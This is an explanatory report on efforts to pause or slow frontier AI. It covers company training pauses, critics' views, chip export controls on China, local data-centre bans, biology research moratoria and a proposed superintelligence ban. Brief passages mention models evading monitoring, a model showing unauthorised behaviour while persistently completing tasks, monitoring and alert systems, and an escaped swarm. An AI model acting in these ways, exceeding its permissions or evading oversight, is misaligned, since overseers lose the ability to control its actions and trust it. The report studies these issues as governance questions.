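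Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry about an overhang of unused pre-training methods, so they would prefer to limit research into those methods too. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His list covers more of what could go wrong, but companies would find it harder to agree on a limit for each item than on a single number.

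### What the companies have done

Some companies have also acted on their own, though none for very long:

| Company | What it stopped or changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | From September, until confident in its safeguards |
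| Anthropic | Access for embedded evaluators | Ongoing |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities | 14 days after training each one |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The evaluators are the only outsiders in a position to check Anthropic's other promises, because someone without their access can't tell whether a training run has started or which model a researcher is using. They don't delay anything themselves, and they take up some staff time and increase the risk that secrets will leak.

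The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and it delays research by less than 14 days because work continues with older models. If a new model would make research $s$ times as fast, waiting $w$ days sets research back by $w(1-1/s)$ days of progress at the new speed. When the new model doubles the speed, Anthropic's wait causes a delay of seven days, and the proposed legal wait would cause one of 30 to 45. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that AI could reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude. These delays would then total about six weeks under Anthropic's wait and six to nine months under the legal one.

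The delay in pre-training is a larger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month gap that Ho and colleagues found among the ten best models. But the company can look for better methods while it waits. By the same researchers' estimates, these could recover a little over half of the lost progress, which would reduce the real delay to about three weeks.

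OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its summer slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored each kind of work as it met new security requirements. It also expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. These measures are good evidence that OpenAI used the time for safety. But The Next Web, describing the company's figures, wrote that its compute "moved rather than stopped", so much of its other research probably continued.

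In September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Altman and Brockman say the pause in training that month came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release a model, but they mostly have to rely on the company's own account of what it stopped internally.

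Publishing the loss figures was a small sacrifice too, since competitors can use them to see how OpenAI's pre-training is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing them, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve. Cooperation in a repeated game can begin this way, when one company takes a risk and a rival reciprocates. There seems to be no public record of a comparable training delay at Google, Meta or xAI.

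In both payoff tables, a company that slows alone gets nothing, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed alone for a few weeks. One likely reason is that the work also protected the companies, since stolen weights or another escaped swarm would be very expensive. OpenAI may also have had other profitable uses for chips it didn't need for training, because in September it was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. These reasons can explain a short delay, but not one that lets a rival take the lead.

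### Whose interests, and how much slower?

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that established companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. A small developer would find it harder to pay for audits, evaluators and monitoring that takes a fifth as much compute as the work itself. The leaders would also keep their lead if everyone slowed equally, which Amodei presents as an advantage of coordination. But Amodei opposes a federal law that would override stricter state laws, and he opposes shielding AI companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want both. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would also spare most newcomers.

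Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objects that the companies are acting out of self-interest and offering to police themselves. He is right to distrust promises that only the company can check, and most of OpenAI's pauses are promises of this kind. His objection about self-interest is weaker, because a slowdown that also suits the companies is more likely to last. If Congress passed the law that Amodei wants, it would largely replace self-policing.

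US antitrust law is a practical obstacle because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products might be one. A good motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. Amodei is presumably referring partly to antitrust law when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that laboratories could adopt individually, which is legally safer but gives each company less assurance about what the others will do. A law that bound all of them would largely avoid the problem, since they would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with competitors.

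Other critics think the companies are offering far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he wants the car to stop. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but he revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic's delays are far shorter than that.

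In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread as rivals compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a harsher statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, had written of the two leading companies that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for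 someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The organisers of the November statement also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Dropping that promise makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, since slowing alone is the worst outcome in both payoff tables. But the promise might also have reassured those rivals that Anthropic would hold back. The proposed law would partly replace it with a conditional one, since Anthropic would accept limits that applied to its competitors too.

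Amodei does not want that law to impose a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks its benefits are too great to give up, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe companies could not build it safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

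## Slowing AI through chips and data centres

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow the most capable of those states, China, by restricting its access to advanced chips. The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead rather than to gain time for safety. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls by the think tank CSIS. Meanwhile, voters in dozens of American towns have begun to block the data centres that house the chips.

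### From design to finished chip

An AI chip has two main parts, as Epoch AI explains in a study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The logic die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Making a chip takes five steps:

1. **Design.** Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei lay out billions of transistors, using specialised and largely American software.
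2. **Lithography machines.** These use light to print the design onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns, and export rules keep those out of China.
3. **Manufacture.** TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies for Nvidia. SMIC, its closest Chinese counterpart, has to use older lithography machines.
4. **Memory.** Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's HBM by stacking memory dies on top of one another. CXMT, a Chinese company, is still expanding its production.
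5. **Packaging.** A factory joins the logic and memory with thousands of tiny wires.

Few companies can do any of this well, because each step takes very expensive equipment and years of practice. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest design. A less mature factory also wastes more silicon. If defects occur at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area $A$ has none is $e^{-DA}$. With a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. Huawei shrank its dies by about this much between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to increase the share that work.

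### Four years of rules

The US government has tightened its controls, loosened them and tightened them again:

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Restricted sales of HBM |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips |
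| April 2025 | Halted sales to China of the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the much stronger H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

The 2022 rules also stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories, according to Caixin's *EXPORT RESTRICTION TIMELINE* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that until 2026 the government's default was to refuse a licence for any high-end AI chip.

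President Trump's decision to allow exports of the H200 chip to China was the largest loosening of export controls. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the security think tank CNAS, calls the chip a significant step up from anything China could make. In return for allowing the sales, the government wanted a quarter of the revenue. The constitution forbids export taxes, so the government required the chips to pass through the United States for laboratory tests and charged a 25% tariff when they arrived.

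The Chinese government limited the effect of this loosening by blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia stopped selling to China altogether, even though it had US approval, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

The latest rule took effect two days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when a data centre anywhere gives Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil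 and Thailand. Because it restricts the supply of chips for remote access instead of treating each remote login as an export, the rule avoids much of the legal difficulty with Lutnick's June order against Anthropic.

### How much compute China has

The best-documented example of China's shortage is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat they could remove, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips each building probably held.

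The Horinger data centre has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Given the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

A single site is an imperfect guide because developers can spread training over several. The United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Tao (2025) cites in *China's AI compute centers*. The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as much.

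China has a much greater shortage of chips than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. In 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei had claimed a year earlier that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* (2025).

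DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of the meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind its American rivals and had about a twentieth of their compute. Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to present the problem as one that money could help solve. He also blamed lower investment, and said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Lifting export controls would not have removed that financial limit.

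### Smuggled, rented and home-made compute

Chinese developers have had more compute than Huawei's output suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

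AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. If the estimate is right, the quantity that reached China was comparable to all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

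Renting chips in data centres abroad was easier than smuggling them into China, and it was often legal until a new rule in November 2026. Moonshot got most of its Nvidia compute this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information summarised in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). After the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned investors the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, and *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports similar warnings from Tencent. These warnings are fairly good evidence that the rule hurts Chinese companies, because companies don't usually alarm investors without a reason.

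Huawei's growth has also depended on foreign parts. It made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 2026 chips use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and that another half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through the end of 2028.

Critics of the controls say they push China to develop its own chips. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) quotes experts who expect a short-term shortage and a stronger incentive to replace American technology. The incentive is real, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that China's policy of self-reliance is not just a response to the controls. Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, but for now it lacks the memory and better factories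 to make more.

Selling China more chips would also have had a large effect, so withholding them probably makes a difference. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

### The lag without controls

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three months to 18 months. DeepSeek's estimate is the highest, and Finke's is seven months. The export controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have less money.

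Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much compute matters. If two developers have equally good methods but one has $n$ times less compute, it trails by

$$\frac{0.168 \ln n}{0.55}$$

years, because capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of $\ln n$ and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about eight months behind, and one with a twentieth would be 11 months behind. A shortage of compute could therefore explain the whole of Finke's seven months.

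If Chinese developers could have afforded three times as much compute without the controls, then by the same formula a seven-month lag would have been four months shorter, or about three months. If money was the main limit and they could have afforded only 50% more, the controls account for less than two months of the lag.

These figures could easily be wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute Chinese developers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The formula also leaves out copying, which lets a developer keep up with less compute, and any better methods that Chinese researchers found because they were short of chips. Economists could study ChatGPT's block in Italy by comparing Italians with people in France, but there is no country similar to China that could buy chips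 freely to use as a comparison.

The November rule might have been a test, but American companies had begun cracking down on distillation two months earlier. In October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that the gap of three to six months could grow to nine if they could no longer learn from American models' outputs. If the gap grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

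The lag between the best models is also an incomplete measure of the controls' effect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up on tests while the United States kept far more compute for putting AI to use. A developer with few chips may be able to train one very good model but not run thousands of copies as research agents. The controls may therefore slow AI-assisted research in China more than they slow improvement in its best model's test scores.

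### Stopping data centres town by town

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and in 40 of them chose to limit data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) counts 50 measures for the whole year, including votes due in December. Of these, 24 are bans or moratoria, ten are advisory, nine concern a particular project, and seven set rules for approving projects.

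Many of the bans apply to data centres that use at least 25 megawatts, enough to power roughly 18,000 H100s. That threshold would allow ordinary data centres but block any site large enough for frontier training. The moratoria usually halt permits for 180 days or a year. On 8 December, the town of Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on a 180-day moratorium. Officials there had lowered its size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, as McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

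*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that these voters were angry about electricity costs and pollution. Most were not trying to slow AI. A company could meet their objections by paying for its own power or building elsewhere, but neither would make AI safer.

CNBC thought the ballot results would complicate the industry's expansion, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But a town's ban doesn't stop developers from building in the next town, and no state held a statewide vote. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed, and now hope to put it to voters in 2027.

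It is too early to know how many of the rejected projects will move. Moving one takes time, because the developer needs new land, permits and a grid connection. Even so, losing a few sites would barely slow frontier AI development. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a company with 5% less compute than planned would be about six days behind schedule. If local opposition spread until it halved the company's compute, the delay would be two and a half months.

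A federal moratorium on new data centres would stop companies from moving their projects to another town. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Companies could still build abroad or put better chips into the data centres they already have. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, the previous generation. A moratorium could therefore allow several more years of growth in compute unless it also limited the chips in existing data centres.

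### How long a shortage of chips works

Italy's order against ChatGPT applied to a model that OpenAI had already finished. A shortage of chips can prevent a developer from training a model at all, which leaves nothing to release or leak. It also works without the developer's cooperation. DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that European law didn't apply to it, but a developer can't get around a chip shortage by rejecting a regulator's authority. Chips are also harder to pass on than a model's weights. When Huang denied that anyone was smuggling chips, he pointed out that one of Nvidia's larger systems weighs nearly two tonnes.

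Restricting the supply of chips takes effect slowly, because buyers keep the chips they already own, and the effect later fades as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed to match a given model sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute that the model originally needed could match it in about 15 months. With a hundredth, it would take about two years and seven months. Making the shortage ten times worse adds only about 15 months to the delay, and less if the developer can copy its rivals.

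Chinese hardware will probably take longer to catch up than Chinese methods. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Huawei's chips should remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines before then. A breakthrough or more smuggling could narrow the gap sooner.

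Export controls on chips to China have not slowed the leading American AI companies. Advanced chips were in short supply, so most of those Nvidia couldn't sell to China had other buyers waiting, and the controls changed who got computing power more than the total amount available. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could probably slow everyone by limiting the total supply, since few companies elsewhere can replace their suppliers. But they would have to restrict sales to their own companies' best customers, which none of them has tried.

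## Research moratoria in biology

People who want an AI pause often point to biology, where scientists and governments have halted some research. The 2023 open letter mentions limits on altering human embryos and on making viruses more dangerous, and Grace adds a voluntary halt to some genetic experiments in the 1970s. Sceptics reply that these examples are a poor guide to AI because it is so profitable and so useful to rival countries.

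### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the first alarm to a summer course in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people and contacted Berg, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

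Two years later, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and another of Berg's students cloned animal DNA in *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA in this way, so most of molecular biology could carry on.

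The 11 signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the halt would prevent some worthwhile experiments. They were asking for a stop before anyone had seen harm, which LeCun opposed for AI in 2023. Cohen and Boyer were among the signatories, although they had as much to gain as anyone from continuing.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret experiment could have gone unnoticed. But only a few groups were ready to do this work, and scientists gained little from results they couldn't publish.

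The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and partly lifted it, as *Trust in Science* explains. Most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, but the most dangerous experiments remained banned. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a committee of European biologists worked on guidelines for Western Europe during the same years.

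The moratorium did not stop people from preparing to make money. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, with a commercial prize at stake, a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules. These rules were milder than the complete halt on some experiments that scientists had kept to when there was little to sell.

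The seven-month pause produced a workable set of precautions, which most pauses do not. Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar had treated safety as a purely technical question and left out the public and the wider ethical issues. Over the following years, biologists came to see the dangers as much smaller than they had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules. By 1977 Berg was unsure whether he would do it again, though he told a television interviewer, quoted in Distillations, that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do."

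### Pausing gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. According to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, this led to a year-long moratorium on such work.

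The US government paused new funding for some virus research on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at its own laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced that no federal agency would provide new money for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. The health department, HHS, said the government had stopped work under existing contracts but asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

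NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, so about half of the projects were interrupted for much less than the full three years and two months. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the decision, but some said the framework didn't settle how to publish the results responsibly.

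A funding pause can stop only government-funded work. A company or a foreign laboratory with its own money could legally have done the same experiments during the pause. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this work went elsewhere.

The government halted such research again in 2025 on President Trump's orders. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, then banned federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. An independent body will review proposals that might fall under the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue their guidance and the review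 system is running.

The new policy covers slightly more private work than the 2014 pause did. Universities that receive federal money for biology must report each year on risky research funded by other sources. But institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy leaves out most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms.

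Defining the banned research has been as hard as enforcing the ban. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, so researchers could easily tell whether it applied to them. The 2026 policy covers work on any pathogen if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which is much more open to argument. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a rule against causing pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. People drafting an AI pause would face the same choice between a clear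 threshold that misses some dangerous models and a broad one that catches harmless ones.

### Babies from edited embryos

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. If the embryo becomes a baby, that person can pass the changes on to future generations. Many countries forbid such heritable editing, and NPR (2025) reported that US regulations do too. Grace considers this a notable example of restraint because countries held back without an explicit agreement, even though edited populations might make them more competitive.

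In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he said he had edited when they were embryos. A court later revealed a third child. Scientific American reports that he spent three years in prison and was fined 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The punishment may have deterred others, as nobody has publicly announced another such birth since. But neither the informal moratorium among scientists nor Chinese regulation prevented the births, and the public learned of the twins from He's own announcement.

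Commercial interest has grown anyway. Undark (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as start-ups that were considering the technology. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports that the new company wants to show that the benefits of editing out disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

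Laboratory research has also continued, because many of the rules forbid pregnancies rather than experiments. Tangermann (2026) reported in June, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited embryos at the single-cell stage without starting any pregnancies. If governments lifted the ban, clinics could immediately use methods accumulated over years. Critics of an AI pause worry about a similar overhang, and a ban on releasing AI models would have the same weakness.

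### Technologies that people turned down

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked for other cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harm to others. So far it has investigated three, none of them among the biological moratoria described here:

- **Geoengineering.** Putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at perhaps a thousandth of that cost. Scientists and environmental groups have prevented most of the necessary experiments.
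- **Nuclear power.** Some countries banned it, and others made it far more expensive through regulation.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers could have infected volunteers to test Covid vaccines sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until after several vaccines had been approved.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulators back them. Scientists have a lot of influence early on, but a norm that depends on them can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

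The group acknowledges that the biggest weakness in its evidence is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. Cooling the planet would benefit everyone, so no company could collect the trillions it would be worth. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing two months earlier. AI companies can charge for what they make, so they face a much stronger temptation to proceed.

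Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a broader reason for doubt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he accepts that technology only opens a door, but argues that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must adopt it or lose out. Geoengineering and challenge trials were fairly easy to resist because declining them didn't leave anyone vulnerable to a rival. Embryo editing is harder for his argument to explain. But any national advantage from it would appear only after the children grew up, at least 20 years later, whereas a better AI model can help its owner within weeks.

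### How AI compares

The three moratoria differ from one another almost as much as they differ from a pause in training frontier AI:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Embryo editing for birth | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Several research groups | 21 US projects, plus others abroad | Potentially many fertility clinics | A few companies |
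| Cost of the work | Low | Moderate, mostly for secure laboratories | Low | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
| Money at stake | Little at first | Little | Possibly a lot, if it became legal | Enormous |
| Visibility of a breach | Low until publication | Low outside federal grants | Low until someone announces a birth | Data centres are visible, but their work isn't |
| What ended the halt | Agreed precautions | A federal review process | Nothing yet | No comparable halt so far |

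The small number of developers is the best reason to think an AI pause could work. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of breaking a pause in a given year. The chance that none does is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. If 1,000 clinics could edit embryos and each had a 0.1% chance of breaking a moratorium in a given year, the chance that none did would be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The high cost of frontier training helps keep the number of AI developers low, although better methods will let more developers reach any fixed level of capability.

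An AI pause might also need to be much more reliable than the ban on embryo editing. Editing the embryos of three children was a serious breach of medical ethics but did not endanger the world, so most people would still call that ban a success. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk. Gain-of-function research is the closest match, since one escaped virus could start a pandemic. The US pause on that research did not cover experiments with private or foreign funding.

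The comparison between biology and AI fails most clearly on funding. NIH could slow biologists by withholding grants because they had few other ways to pay for their work. Investors and customers fund AI companies, and most of them want the companies to go faster. AI Impacts put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023, and it has grown greatly since. Some scientists broke the recombinant DNA guidelines for a far smaller reward. A government that wanted to slow AI would therefore have to rely on the law or on control of the chip supply, rather than on its own funding.

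A breach would in some ways be harder to hide in AI than in biology, because satellites can photograph a large data centre but cannot detect embryo editing. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, whereas they could recognise an unauthorised nuclear reactor on sight, even during construction.

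Ending an AI pause might be harder still. The scientists at Asilomar could replace their moratorium within seven months because microbiologists had long experience containing dangerous germs in laboratories. AI developers have no agreed precautions that would make a given level of capability safe. Without them, a pause could drag on like the ban on edited babies, or end before anyone had settled the underlying safety question. For example, the United States lifted its gain-of-function pause in 2017 and imposed a broader one less than eight years later.

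## A treaty to halt advanced AI, and how it could be checked

The moratorium on recombinant DNA ended once scientists had agreed on precautions. The most ambitious proposals for AI would apply the same logic on a much larger scale, stopping the development of superintelligence everywhere until people know how to build it safely.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. By the end of that month the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter. Signatories included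 eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

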